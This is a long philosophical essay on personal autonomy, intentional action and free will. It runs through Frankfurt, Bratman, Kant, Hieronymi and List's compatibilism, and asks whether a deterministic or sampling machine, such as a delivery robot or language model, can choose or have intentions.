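The theories of Frankfurt, Watson and Velleman could all apply to a person at a single moment. Michael Bratman thought they neglected how people live over time. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three features of adult humans: they reflect on their motives, make plans and adopt policies in advance, and think of themselves as agents who begin projects and later finish them.

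Bratman's solution was the self-governing policy, a general intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. It is not a policy in the engineer's sense. Suppose a man who used to drink heavily has a self-governing policy of giving no weight to his desire for a drink. At a wedding he still feels the desire, but he doesn't count it in favour of wine when choosing between wine and water. Someone without the policy might also choose water, but because the thought of a hangover outweighed the desire.

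According to Bratman, such policies can represent where a person stands because they help to unify his life over time. The man at the wedding is carrying out what he resolved last year, and he expects to keep to it next year. A passing whim doesn't connect him with his past and future in this way. A self-governing policy remains open to revision, so it can represent where he stands even if he is able to disown it.

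But a person can keep up a resolution out of inertia after it has stopped mattering to him. Bratman required the person to be satisfied with his policy, meaning roughly that it doesn't conflict with his other self-governing policies. Someone too tired or depressed to question an old commitment might still meet this condition. Hinchman objects that an intention is worth standing by because of a standard for how a person keeps himself coherent over time, and that we cannot explain this standard by asking which attitudes have the authority to represent his point of view.

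Bratman's theory also seems too demanding if it applies to every action. A man who decides on the spur of the moment to spend an afternoon flying a kite with his daughter may have no policy about kites or spontaneity, but he isn't failing to govern himself. The theory is more convincing about what it takes to govern one's life as a whole.

### Responding to reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories like Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's coherentist, because they require an agent's motives to agree with some attitude that represents her point of view. They don't require this attitude to be sensible or to have any particular origin. A coherentist can therefore accept that the happy addict is autonomous, even if no consideration would make him stop.

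Other philosophers find this hard to accept. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what a person would do if the reasons were different. They were writing about moral responsibility, but the same idea has become a leading account of autonomy.

A woman pours herself a glass of wine after work and, having no reason not to, drinks it. To test whether she controls what she does in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, we keep the process that leads to her drinking the same and change the reasons. If the hospital had called to say that her son had broken his arm and she needed to drive there, she would have seen this as a sufficient reason not to drink and poured the wine away for that reason. The process that actually leads her to drink is therefore responsive to reasons.

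Fischer and Ravizza divided this ability into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. They set a stricter requirement for receptivity. The woman must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. If she thought that having to drive ten miles was a reason not to drink, but that having to drive twenty was not, we would doubt that she understood either. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same process is at work and she acts differently because of a reason. If it required more, nobody who gave in to temptation would be responsible for it.

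Frankfurt's unwilling addict is receptive to reasons but not reactive to them. If the hospital had rung, he would have seen why he should leave the syringe alone but used it anyway.

Mele objected that reacting to a sufficient reason in a single situation is not enough for control. He imagined a man so afraid of open spaces that he hasn't left his house for years and cannot even go next door to his daughter's wedding. The man would run outside if the house were on fire, so he would react to at least one sufficient reason, but it is hard to believe that he is in control when he stays home from the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the fire would set off a different process in him, but they would then need a way to tell the two processes apart, and they offered no general theory of this. Requiring him to react to a wider range of reasons is more promising, although it makes control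 a matter of degree.

A different objection is that people who misjudge their reasons may govern themselves badly but still govern themselves. A man who gives his savings to a fraudulent guru has still made the decision himself. Some philosophers, including John Christman, therefore require only that a person can reason from her own beliefs and desires, use them to examine her motives, and change any motives that don't hold up. On this view, autonomy doesn't require her conclusions to be correct, but it does require that she is really reasoning, and she can also be wrong about whether she is.

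On either version, Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to recognise something as counting for or against what it does, and to act accordingly. Behaving differently in different circumstances is not enough. The delivery robot brakes when a pedestrian is ahead and not when the road is clear, but an automatic supermarket door is about as sensitive to pedestrians.

### Kant's law

Immanuel Kant, who made autonomy a central idea in ethics, set a stricter standard. He held that the will is autonomous when it gives itself the law on which it acts, and that this law must be one that could hold for every rational being. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a person who is autonomous in this way as both setting universal principles and following them.

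Kant describes a man who needs money and can get it only by promising to repay it, which he knows he won't be able to do. His principle, which Kant calls a maxim, is to make false promises whenever he is short of money. If this were a universal law, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get money by making one. So he cannot will that everyone should act on his maxim. If he refrained from making the promise only because he was afraid of being caught, he would be doing what the moral law requires, but fear would have determined his will. Kant would call this heteronomy, or rule by something else.

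The man who avoids lying because he fears being caught meets most of the other conditions. He may approve of his caution, think it wise, follow it as a policy and be ready to drop it if the risk disappeared. Kant's standard excludes him because of where his principle gets its authority. Most people who talk about a patient's or citizen's autonomy mean something less demanding. They would say a woman governs herself when she takes up the cello because she likes the sound.

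Kant's view also makes wrongdoing puzzling. If a person governs herself only when she obeys the moral law, she seems not to govern herself when she does wrong, and it is unclear why she should answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* mention Kant's reply that the wrongdoer chooses to defy the laws of her own reason and that nothing further grounds this choice. One can also read Kant as saying that autonomy is a capacity of every rational will, even when a person fails to use it. That reading makes wrongdoers accountable, but it no longer distinguishes how they act from how good people act.

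### What we do not do on purpose

None of these theories suggests that someone could govern herself without being able to act intentionally. But this leaves open whether every part of her self-government must be an intentional action.

Omissions are one reason to doubt that self-government always takes intentional action. A man who once went to church every week gradually lost his faith. He never decided to stop going, and he now sleeps through the service without giving it a thought. His absence isn't intentional, since he is asleep, but it reflects what he believes and values, and he would defend it if asked. It expresses his self-government better than going only to keep his mother quiet would.

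Someone could plausibly object that the omission is autonomous only because he could go to church on purpose, and could decide not to. His autonomy would then depend on what he is able to do intentionally, but this omission still wouldn't be an intentional action.

If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the Earth is flat, you can't form the belief to get the money, however much you want it, because the money gives you no reason to think that the Earth is flat. Pamela Hieronymi argues that we nevertheless control our beliefs, through what she calls evaluative control. On her account, to believe something is to have settled for oneself whether it is true, and the belief changes as our view of the evidence changes. Because a belief embodies our answer to a question, other people can ask for our reasons and criticise us if those reasons are bad.

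Hieronymi contrasts this with managerial control, the kind we have over furniture. We decide how we want a thing to be and then make it so. People can manage their beliefs too, for instance by avoiding a newspaper that upsets them, but they form most of their beliefs by considering what is true.

She extends the account to emotions such as resentment, which involves taking someone to have wronged you. In *Free Agency*, Watson similarly remarked that most emotions, unlike lust, include beliefs and some kind of valuation. For example, a woman might stop resenting a colleague when she learns that he was ill. Her resentment ends because her view of what he did has changed, not because she performed an act of ceasing to resent him.

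A critic can fairly object that evaluative control isn't sufficient for self-government, because a belief can be a person's own without being autonomous. Someone raised in a cult can give reasons for her beliefs and answer for them, and we may still doubt that she thinks for herself. But if she has also examined her beliefs freely and would change them for good reasons, it is hard to see why we should deny that they are autonomous merely because she didn't form them on purpose.

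Intentions raise the same problem. On Hieronymi's view, to intend to do something is to have settled the question whether to do it. If forming an intention could be autonomous only when done intentionally, then on the causal theory of action a person would need an earlier intention to form it, and another before that. Mele avoids this regress by treating a decision as a mental action of forming an intention, which doesn't require an earlier intention to form that particular one. But he agrees that people acquire many intentions without deciding, as when someone reaches her office and unlocks the door. If self-government includes acquiring intentions this way, it includes things that are not intentional actions.

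### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has been taught, and believes, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. He meets two armed men looking for runaway slaves, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he can't tell them the truth. He says the man is white, and afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

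Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own judgement about what is best. Huck's case is unusual because he does the right thing by acting against a mistaken judgement. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the case to philosophers' attention in 1974, described it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks that this gives Huck too little credit. In her reading, weeks of talking with Jim about his hopes and fears have led Huck to see him as a fellow human being, and this stops Huck from betraying him. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to what makes the betrayal wrong, even though he doesn't believe that it is a reason against betraying Jim.

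Huck tells the lie on purpose, to protect Jim, so his case doesn't count against the claim that autonomous actions must be intentional. It does challenge the idea that a person governs himself only when he acts on his considered judgement. By Watson's early standard, Huck's desire to protect Jim overrides his values, much as the craving overrides the addict's. Frankfurt's standard depends on which desire Huck wants to act on, and while he is paddling towards the men, that is presumably the desire to turn Jim in.

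A lecturer at Pomona College asks students whether a person might be freer when she acts on her first-order desires than when she acts on her desires about those desires. Huck seems to be an example. His concern for Jim fits much of what he feels and notices, while his judgement comes from what others have told him. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have proposed that an action expresses the person to the extent that it comes from attitudes well integrated with the rest of her mind, whether or not she endorses them.

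One can resist this by separating praise from self-government. Arpaly's argument is primarily about praise, and perhaps Huck acted well without governing himself. Huck would probably agree, since he thinks he failed to do what he had resolved to do. The drawback is that we would then have to say he would have governed himself better if he had overcome his concern for Jim and turned him in. Watson could avoid this by treating Huck's belief about stealing as an attitude he has merely absorbed, like the aversion to divorce. But the woman who feels that aversion sees no justification for it, whereas Huck sincerely thinks his belief is correct.

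So an action can probably be self-governed without following the agent's explicit judgement. An agent that responds to good reasons without recognising them as good may be partly governing itself. Reflection still matters, though, because Huck would govern himself more fully if he could ask whether what people had taught him was true.

### Which version of the premise survives

Premise 1 is false of self-government on the event reading, which says that only intentional actions can be autonomous. The man asleep on Sunday morning, the believer who weighs the evidence and the woman whose resentment fades are all counterexamples. Limiting the premise to actions, as bioethicists do, makes it plausible, but then it no longer covers beliefs, emotions or the forming of intentions.

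The agent reading requires only that an autonomous agent be capable of intentional action. Rubel and colleagues distinguish the capacity for self-government from its exercise, and observe that a hostage keeps the capacity while her captors prevent her from using it. Similarly, a sleeping man keeps his capacity for intentional action, so the counterexamples to the event reading don't count against the agent reading. Christman includes this requirement in his theory, on which an autonomous person must be able to form intentions that carry out her values.

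A counterexample to the agent reading would be an agent that governed itself but could never do anything on purpose. Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and have thoughts, feelings and desires about the weather but no disposition to behave in any way. If they also revised their beliefs when the evidence changed, they might have evaluative control over their opinions. But self-government means directing one's conduct, and they have none. If they could choose what to think about next, they would be directing something, but that choice would naturally count as a mental action done on purpose.

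The agent reading therefore remains tenable, and premise 2 has to hold for everything a system can do. Like the Weather Watchers, a machine that formed well-founded beliefs but never did anything on purpose would not be a counterexample to premise 1.

### The capacities these theories require

The philosophers discussed here describe self-government mostly by what an agent can do. Frankfurt says that being human isn't essential to being a person in his sense, although he assumes that no other known species qualifies. His later work and that of philosophers such as Agnieszka Jaworska focus on caring, which they understand as a lasting pattern of emotions. Anyone who thinks that emotions require a certain kind of body will therefore count such a body as a further condition. No single theory includes every condition on the following list, and Kant's condition goes beyond what most of the other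 theories require.

- The agent can act on purpose, by committing itself to a result and guiding what it does towards that result.
- It can evaluate its own motives or ends, and doesn't merely calculate how to achieve them.
- Its evaluations normally influence which motive prevails.
- It can commit itself over time, both to courses of action and to what it will count as a reason, and it can reconsider these commitments.
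- It can recognise a range of reasons in an intelligible pattern, and would act differently in at least some cases because of them.
- It can work out what follows from its own beliefs and aims, and change its mind as a result.
- On Kant's view, it can act on a principle because the principle could hold for every rational agent.

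## Whether computing an action from an input rules out choice

A machine with all of these capacities would still compute its outputs, and some people think this alone would prevent it from choosing anything. When the delivery robot's sensors register the man in the doorway, its program can produce only one command. The robot therefore seems to have had no choice about stopping, which makes it odd to say it stopped on purpose. If no computing system can choose, the strong reading of premise 2 looks much more plausible.

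### From observation to action

At each step, the robot receives an observation o, such as a camera image with some distance readings. It already has a stored state s, which includes its map, its destination and a record of the last few seconds. The program updates the state and then selects an action a:

s′ = f(s, o)

a = g(s′)

If a man at the kerb is walking towards the road, f uses the image and the stored state to compute a new state that includes this fact, and g returns the braking command. The new state is then stored for the next step. Together, f and g are the robot's policy.

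Because each state depends on the one before it, the action depends on the robot's starting state and everything it has observed since, not just on the latest image. If someone tells the robot in the morning to avoid a street, it may take a detour in the afternoon with nothing in view to prompt it. A system that computes outputs from inputs can therefore do more than react to what is in front of it. But the same starting state and observations will always lead to the same action.

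A language model follows a similar pattern, usually with a random draw at the end. It takes the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the model starts again with that token added to the text. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

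p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is a number called the temperature, which the developer or user sets.

Suppose a language model directs the delivery robot, and its only candidates for the next token are "wait", with a score of 2, and "go", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "wait" is e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73, and that of "go" is about 0.27. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches zero, the robot almost always waits.

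### What a random draw adds

The draw does not give the robot a choice, even though it makes it possible for the robot to go as well as wait. To make the draw, the program generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks "wait" if the number is below 0.73. If two robots are in exactly the same state, with the same map, instructions and scores, one might draw 0.41 and wait while the other draws 0.86 and goes. Only the number explains why they acted differently, and neither robot influenced it. Any control they have comes from the process that produced the scores, and they would have it without the draw.

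The number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Engineers could replace it with a device that counts radioactive decays. The draw might then be undetermined, but the robot would have no more control over it than before. McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of AI research, agreed with those who think it makes no difference to free will whether a system is probabilistic, quantum mechanical or chaotic.

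If a random quantum event in the woman's brain had settled whether she stopped, her stopping would have been a matter of luck. Randomness can still be useful to an agent. A penalty taker who always shoots left soon becomes predictable to goalkeepers, so he may do better to let a coin toss settle where he shoots. But he controls only whether to toss the coin and whether to follow the result. If a deterministic program makes no choices, adding a random number won't enable it to make any.

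### The parity reply

The woman's body also turns inputs into movements by a mechanism, though part of the case against the robot is that it is only a mechanism. Light from the man's coat reaches her retinas, which send signals to her brain. Her brain then sends signals down her spinal cord, and her leg muscles contract. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List quotes Daniel Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. List argues that if people can have free will although they consist of mindless parts, then a machine's mindless parts do not by themselves rule it out.

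This reply only removes one reason for denying that the robot chooses. It doesn't show that the robot does choose, since a cuckoo clock also consists of mindless parts and doesn't choose to strike the hour. A critic could still point to some difference between the two mechanisms, as Jaeger and colleagues do when they claim that organisms can do what no algorithm can. But pointing out that a mechanism moved the robot isn't enough, because a mechanism moved the woman too.

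The rest of the case against the robot concerns determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines roughly as the thesis that the facts about the past and the laws of nature together determine all the facts about the future. Determinism is easy to confuse with fatalism, where the reasoning is that if it is already true that the robot will brake, then it must brake. Philosophers generally regard this reasoning as a mistake, because a statement can be true without being necessary. Determinism is a more serious threat to choice because, if it is true, the past and the laws leave only one possible future.

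### What incompatibilists answer

Incompatibilists hold that nobody has free will if determinism is true. Their best-known argument is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) sets out in its most widely discussed form. It relies on two rules. One is that nobody has a choice about anything logically necessary. The other is that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q. Let P describe the whole world at some time before there were people, let L state the laws of nature, and let Q say that the woman stopped.

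1. If determinism is true, P and L together logically entail Q.
2. So it is logically necessary that if P is true, then L leads to Q, and nobody has a choice about that.
3. Nobody has a choice about P, because it describes the distant past.
4. So nobody has a choice about whether L leads to Q.
5. Nobody has a choice about L, because it states the laws of nature.
6. So nobody has a choice about Q.

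Since Q could describe anything anyone does, the argument implies that people in a deterministic world never have a choice about what they do.

An incompatibilist can accept that the woman and the robot are alike and conclude that neither has free will. Sceptics, who think that nobody has free will, can take this position. But then determinism gives no reason to distinguish machines from people, and the argument about AI is supposed to distinguish them. A sceptic can also agree that the woman stopped on purpose, because on the causal theory of action she did so if her desire, belief and intention caused her to stop in the right way, even if she couldn't have done anything else.

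Libertarians believe that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. They can try to distinguish the woman from the robot by claiming that her decisions are undetermined in a way that makes them her own. But this claim depends on unsettled questions in physics and biology. List notes in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) that a future theory of physics may not retain the indeterminism of quantum mechanics. Scientists also disagree about how much quantum events affect anything as large as an organism. Even if such events affect the woman's decisions, a libertarian has to explain why they give her control when a random number doesn't give the robot control.

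Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. According to List, almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. Some of them deny that a free agent must have been able to do otherwise. They cite Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when he reaffirmed his criticism of the Catholic Church. We don't think this made him less free. Other compatibilists say that the woman could have walked on because she would have done so if she had tried. In the same sense, the robot could have kept going, because its wheels would have kept turning if its program had selected "go".

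List thinks the ability to do otherwise is too easy to have if it only means that a person would succeed if they tried. A man whose obsession is so deep that he could never try to do anything else would still count as able to do otherwise. A general disposition to act differently isn't enough either. A pianist may be able to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly in general, but if she freezes at an audition, there is a clear sense in which she can't play it there. In List's view, Luther could literally have renounced his criticism, although he would have betrayed his values by doing so. List wants to show that even in a deterministic world, more than one action can be possible for an agent.

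### List's three conditions

In his later article on AI, List says that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities, that is, different courses of action it could take.
- It has causal control over its actions, in that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

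He intends these conditions to match distinctions that judges already make. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker does not. So if the doctors were right that Kenneth Parks was sleepwalking, he did not drive across town of his own free will.

These conditions don't include consciousness, which List thinks free will does not conceptually require. Meeting them is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thinking. They also don't require an agent to be unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, so his friends can predict what he will order, but he still chooses his drink. If a robot met the conditions, its free will would belong to the whole system that makes the choices, not to its circuit boards, just as a person's free will belongs to her and not to her brain.

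Whether a machine has beliefs and goals depends on how we define and test for them, and List adapts Dennett's intentional stance to do this. Determinism mainly raises doubts about alternative possibilities and causal control.

### Alternatives at a coarser level

A deterministic device could cycle through four exact states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. An observer might describe it less precisely, saying that it is in state A when its exact state is 1 or 2, and in state B when its exact state is 3 or 4.

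| Exact state now | Exact state next | In the coarser description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A, then A |
| 2 | 3 | A, then B |
| 3 | 4 | B, then B |
| 4 | 1 | B, then A |

In the coarser description, the device is not deterministic, because either A or B can follow A.

List uses a larger model with the same feature to argue that determinism in physics leaves room for alternatives in psychology. The woman's exact physical state fixes her psychological state, but not the reverse, because many different arrangements of her atoms would give her the same beliefs and desires. So even if each physical state has only one possible future, her psychological state may have several, and she may stop in some and walk on in others. List calls an action "agentially possible" if it is compatible with this coarser, psychological description. He thinks the case against compatibilism wrongly assumes that if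 only one future is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent.

His definition also holds fixed the agent's whole past at the coarser level, not just her present state, which makes it a stricter test. After a single step, the four-state device's coarse history leaves it only one possible future. For example, an observer who has seen it go from A to A can work out that it is now in state 2, so B must come next. Other systems can have several possible futures for longer. When a dealer turns over a shuffled pack one card at a time, the order of the cards is fixed, but the cards already on the table don't determine the next one until only one remains.

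The delivery robot might be in a similar position. Suppose it is waiting to cross a road with a late parcel, and there is a gap in the traffic that may be just long enough. Many exact states of its memory fit that description. They might differ in the last digit of a speed estimate, or in the seed of a random-number generator. The program selects "go" in some of these states and "wait" in others, so both actions are possible relative to the description.

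List argues that we should use the coarser description when we ask what an agent can do, because our best explanations of behaviour use it. For example, economists explain what a shopper buys by assuming that she had several options, and adding an option can change what they expect her to do even if she never takes it. List thinks we should believe in whatever our best theories require, and that this applies to options as well as electrons.

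He also appeals to ordinary language, using an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. A judge asks himself whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells him the question makes no sense, because the murderer could not have acted otherwise given the whole situation, including all his own dispositions. But the judge was probably asking what the murderer could have done given only certain aspects of the situation.

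List accepts that his defence would fail if psychology were deterministic, so that a person's psychological history left her only one possible action. He thinks this is unlikely for people, but it is a real possibility for robots. Suppose a robot's planner scores each option using the robot's goals and map, and always selects the highest-scoring option. If the scores belong in the coarser description, that description leaves only one action open. If they don't, the description leaves out what explains the robot's action. List argues that explaining a system's behaviour by its goals presupposes that it has several options, but the robot's scores may rule out all but one of the options that appear in the explanation.

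### Whether the alternatives are only ignored detail

One objection is that the woman's alternatives may seem open only because the psychological description leaves out details, just as the next card in the pack seems open only because nobody can see it.

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, develops this objection with a model of three possible physical histories, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third histories give the agent the same psychological state up to a certain time and different ones afterwards. Given only her psychological state at that time, the second history has a probability of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the third has a probability of 0.625, so she seems to have two possible futures. But if determinism is true, the world is already in one exact physical state, and once we give that state a probability of 1, only one future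 remains. Gebharter concludes that the model could explain why an agent who doesn't know her exact physical state feels free, but doesn't show that she is free.

List could answer that this changes the question. By his definition, what an agent can do depends on her psychological history, so it is irrelevant that further physical facts would rule out some of her options. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that this definition assumes compatibilism. He proposes instead that something is possible for an agent only if it is also physically possible, given the past. He combines this principle with the premise that nobody has a choice about how physical facts fix psychological ones, and so constructs a new version of the consequence argument. He admits that compatibilists can reject the principle, but expects that many will not want to, because they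 would then have to say that an agent can do something physically impossible.

*No Easy Compatibilism* argues that List gets his alternatives by letting either the past or the laws of nature vary, without saying so. Traditional compatibilists do this openly. Some say that if the woman had walked on, the distant past would have been different, and others say that the laws of nature would have been. Many philosophers find both claims hard to accept. The article argues that List also needs to defend one of them and has not done so.

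In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright (2022) accepts that a deterministic system can be indeterministic at a coarser level, but doubts that this settles the traditional problem. Economists need to assume that people have options in order to explain their behaviour, but they are not asking whether people control their actions in the way that blame requires. This criticism matters more for whether a robot could deserve blame than for whether it could choose.

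The critics are right that being open at a coarser level isn't enough for choice, since the next card in the pack is open in the same way. One can also defend compatibilism without the two levels. Knowles does so in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* by relying on the fact that what counts as possible depends on context, and calls List's agent-level approach questionable. The arguments of Gebharter and Birch apply to every deterministic system, so if the woman's brain is deterministic, they apply to her as much as to the robot.

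The worry about the random draw also applies to agential alternatives. If both actions are compatible with everything in the agent's psychology, it may seem a fluke that she does one and not the other. List responds by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for her or what she endorses. Luther could have backed down, but he endorsed standing firm. This answer seems right, but it makes the number of alternatives less important, because the relation between Luther's stand and his reasons is what distinguishes the stand from a fluke.

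### A program that considers what it can do

McCarthy considered alternatives from the point of view of an agent that has to decide. To determine what one part of a deterministic system can do, he imagined disconnecting its outputs and sending other signals in their place. On his account, the part can bring about a result if some series of those signals would, whether or not the part ever does.

In one of his examples, three simple machines all start at 0. Machine 1 sends the number 2 to machine 2, which adds it to its total. The total never goes down, so machine 2 will never be at 1. But it would have been at 1 if machine 1 had sent a 1 instead. So machine 1 can put machine 2 at 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because machine 2 has already received a 2 from machine 1, and anything machine 3 sends is added to that.

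Whether a person can do something depends on where we disconnect her outputs. If we disconnect them at her joints, she can jump over a building, because some series of joint movements would carry her over it. If we disconnect them at the nerves to her muscles, she can't jump over the building, but she can ride a unicycle even if she has never learned. If we disconnect them where she makes decisions, she can't ring the President's secret number, because she doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks that each of these senses of "can" is useful. If we kept narrowing them, we would eventually reach a sense in which people can do only what they actually do, and that sense would be superfluous.

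A program that decides by reasoning needs some sense of "can", because it has not yet computed what it will do. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a program that first works out the consequences of its possible actions and then does the one whose consequences it prefers. If Result(a, s) is the situation that action a would lead to in situation s, the rule for two actions is:

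If the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), do a₁. Otherwise, do a₂.

For example, John is greedy and always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million. His theory of what each action would lead to doesn't include which action he will do, so it leaves both open. He then does the first because he prefers to be richer, and the whole process is deterministic.

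McCarthy counts this as a simple kind of free will, and whether a system has it depends on how it works inside. Two noughts and crosses programs could play exactly the same games, one by comparing the results of its possible moves and the other by looking up each position in a table. Only the program that compares moves has free will in his sense. A system that reacts directly to its situation doesn't have it, and practice often turns a person's deliberate choices into direct reactions. On this view, a robot that works out how long two routes would take and picks the faster one is exercising free will. A robot that brakes for any object within two metres isn't, and the woman on the pavement probably wasn't when she stopped.

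He proposed an experiment to test whether apes compare consequences. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or to the right. The prize bounces off six baffles, which the experimenter sets at random before each trial, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape learned from 32 of them and then succeeded with the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape was predicting where the prize would go and had not merely learned a rule for each setting.

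The alternatives in McCarthy's theory affect what happens, unlike the next card in the pack. The robot takes the faster route because it compared the two routes, and it would have taken the other if the comparison had come out differently. Incompatibilists can object that this shows only why an agent treats several actions as open, not that they really are open. Still, comparing options and acting on the result is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by choosing. If determinism is true, earlier events settled how the comparison would come out, but it doesn't follow that the comparison made no difference.

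Self-government still requires much more than this. Like Frankfurt's wanton, Greedy John never considers whether he should care so much about money.

### Which state makes the difference

If the robot's comparison made a difference to its route, then the robot had something like the causal control in List's third condition. List explains this control by two tests. When a committee member raises his arm to vote yes, his intention to vote yes is the difference-making cause if both of these statements are true:

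1. If he had not had the intention, he would not have raised his arm.
2. If he had had the intention in other similar circumstances, he would also have raised his arm.

The exact state of his brain usually fails the first test, because he would still have voted yes if a few of his neurons had fired slightly differently. So his intention explains the vote better than the exact state does, even though the intention depends on what his neurons are doing.

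The tests also work for the delivery robot. Suppose it stores the estimate that a pedestrian is ahead, and stops. Without the estimate, it would have kept going. It would still have stopped on a cloudier day if different pixels had led to the same estimate. But the exact contents of its memory fail the first test, because the robot would have stopped even if a single pixel had been different. A full description of the computation therefore doesn't show that the estimate had no effect, since the computation produced the estimate and the estimate made the difference to whether the robot stopped.

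Sampling tends to reduce this kind of control. If a language model gives "wait" a probability of 0.73, the robot will go in about a quarter of runs from exactly the same state. Whenever it goes, that state fails the second test, because the robot usually waits in it.

Passing both tests is not enough for intentional action. The climber's intention to drop his partner upsets him so much that he loses his grip. Without that intention, he would have held on. If he would have been just as upset in similar circumstances, as Kelley supposes, the intention passes both tests, yet he did not let go intentionally. List says his account of control can be developed further. It would need something like Frankfurt's guidance to exclude the climber's case.

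### Two explanations of one movement

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) define behaviour as autonomous action if we can explain it as the result of a biological or electronic mechanism and can also reasonably explain it, at least potentially, as the outcome of deliberation about reasons. A mosquito's bite isn't an action, because it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and decided to bite. A hiccup isn't one either. But if a man holds his breath because he has heard that this stops hiccups, that is an action, because we can explain it both by the activity of his neurons and by his reason for doing it.

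Hooker and Kim trace this idea to Kant and concede that it may not fully resolve the conflict between freedom and determinism. An incompatibilist can accept both explanations of why the man held his breath and still insist that he could not have done otherwise. But the idea is a reply to anyone who thinks that explaining an action by circuits rules out explaining it by reasons.

They also argue that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. They apply Kant's reasoning about false promises to anyone who lies simply because it is convenient, and conclude that the liar's reasons are incoherent and cannot explain his behaviour, so the lie isn't an action. This is hard to believe, because the convenience of a lie often explains it without justifying it, and we would normally say that the person lied on purpose. One can accept their definition of action without accepting this conclusion.

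The definition must exclude reasons that merely sound right. Larry had a reason to go to Gus's for cream soda, but that was not why he went. Hooker and Kim describe a self-driving ambulance whose designer has given it many narrow rules for non-emergency patients. Under each rule, it uses its siren on a particular route at a particular time of day if that would be faster. They point out that the real reason for using the siren is to save time. The difference-making tests would support that explanation if the ambulance used its siren whenever that saved time, on any route and at any hour, and left it off otherwise. But the tests would not show whether saving time was the ambulance's own reason or only its designer's.

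## How intention in a machine can be defined and tested

We cannot settle whether saving time was the ambulance's own reason until we know what it would mean for an ambulance to have reasons. We can usually ask people what they were trying to do, and their answers are evidence, though they are sometimes wrong. A machine's answer is much weaker evidence if somebody programmed the machine to give it. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed other tests, some based on how well beliefs and goals explain what a system does, and others on how it would behave if its circumstances changed.

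### The intentional stance

Dennett started from the fact that people can predict a thing's behavior in different ways. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what it will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its wants if its beliefs were true. For example, if a shopkeeper knows that a delivery robot is going to the library and that it has a record of roadworks on the bridge, she can predict that it will use the underpass. An engineer could in principle get the same prediction from the voltages in the robot's circuits, but the calculation would take far longer than the robot's journey.

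Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. List, who quotes this remark, thinks it makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but does not give them the ability.

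If List is right, a defender of premise 2 can accept that the shopkeeper's predictions regularly succeed and look for an explanation other than the robot having beliefs and goals. This option is not available if Dennett is right, because the predictions' regular success would then mean that the robot has beliefs and goals.

List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. The robot's record of the roadworks might count as a belief, and its stored destination as a desire, without either resembling anything a person feels.

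### The thermostat and the chess computer

The intentional stance is useless for some things. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't.

A thermostat is a borderline case of intention. We can describe it as a mechanism that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a set level, or as an agent that wants the room to stay near that level. The two descriptions are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions, so saying that the thermostat wants something adds nothing.

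A chess computer seems a better candidate for a choice-making agent, because it considers every legal move and picks the one that its scoring function rates highest. But List thinks we should not call it one. We can describe it without mentioning goals or options, as a device whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns a next position to each. He thinks this description explains the computer's play equally well, and he would ascribe choice only when doing so explains a system clearly better than the alternatives.

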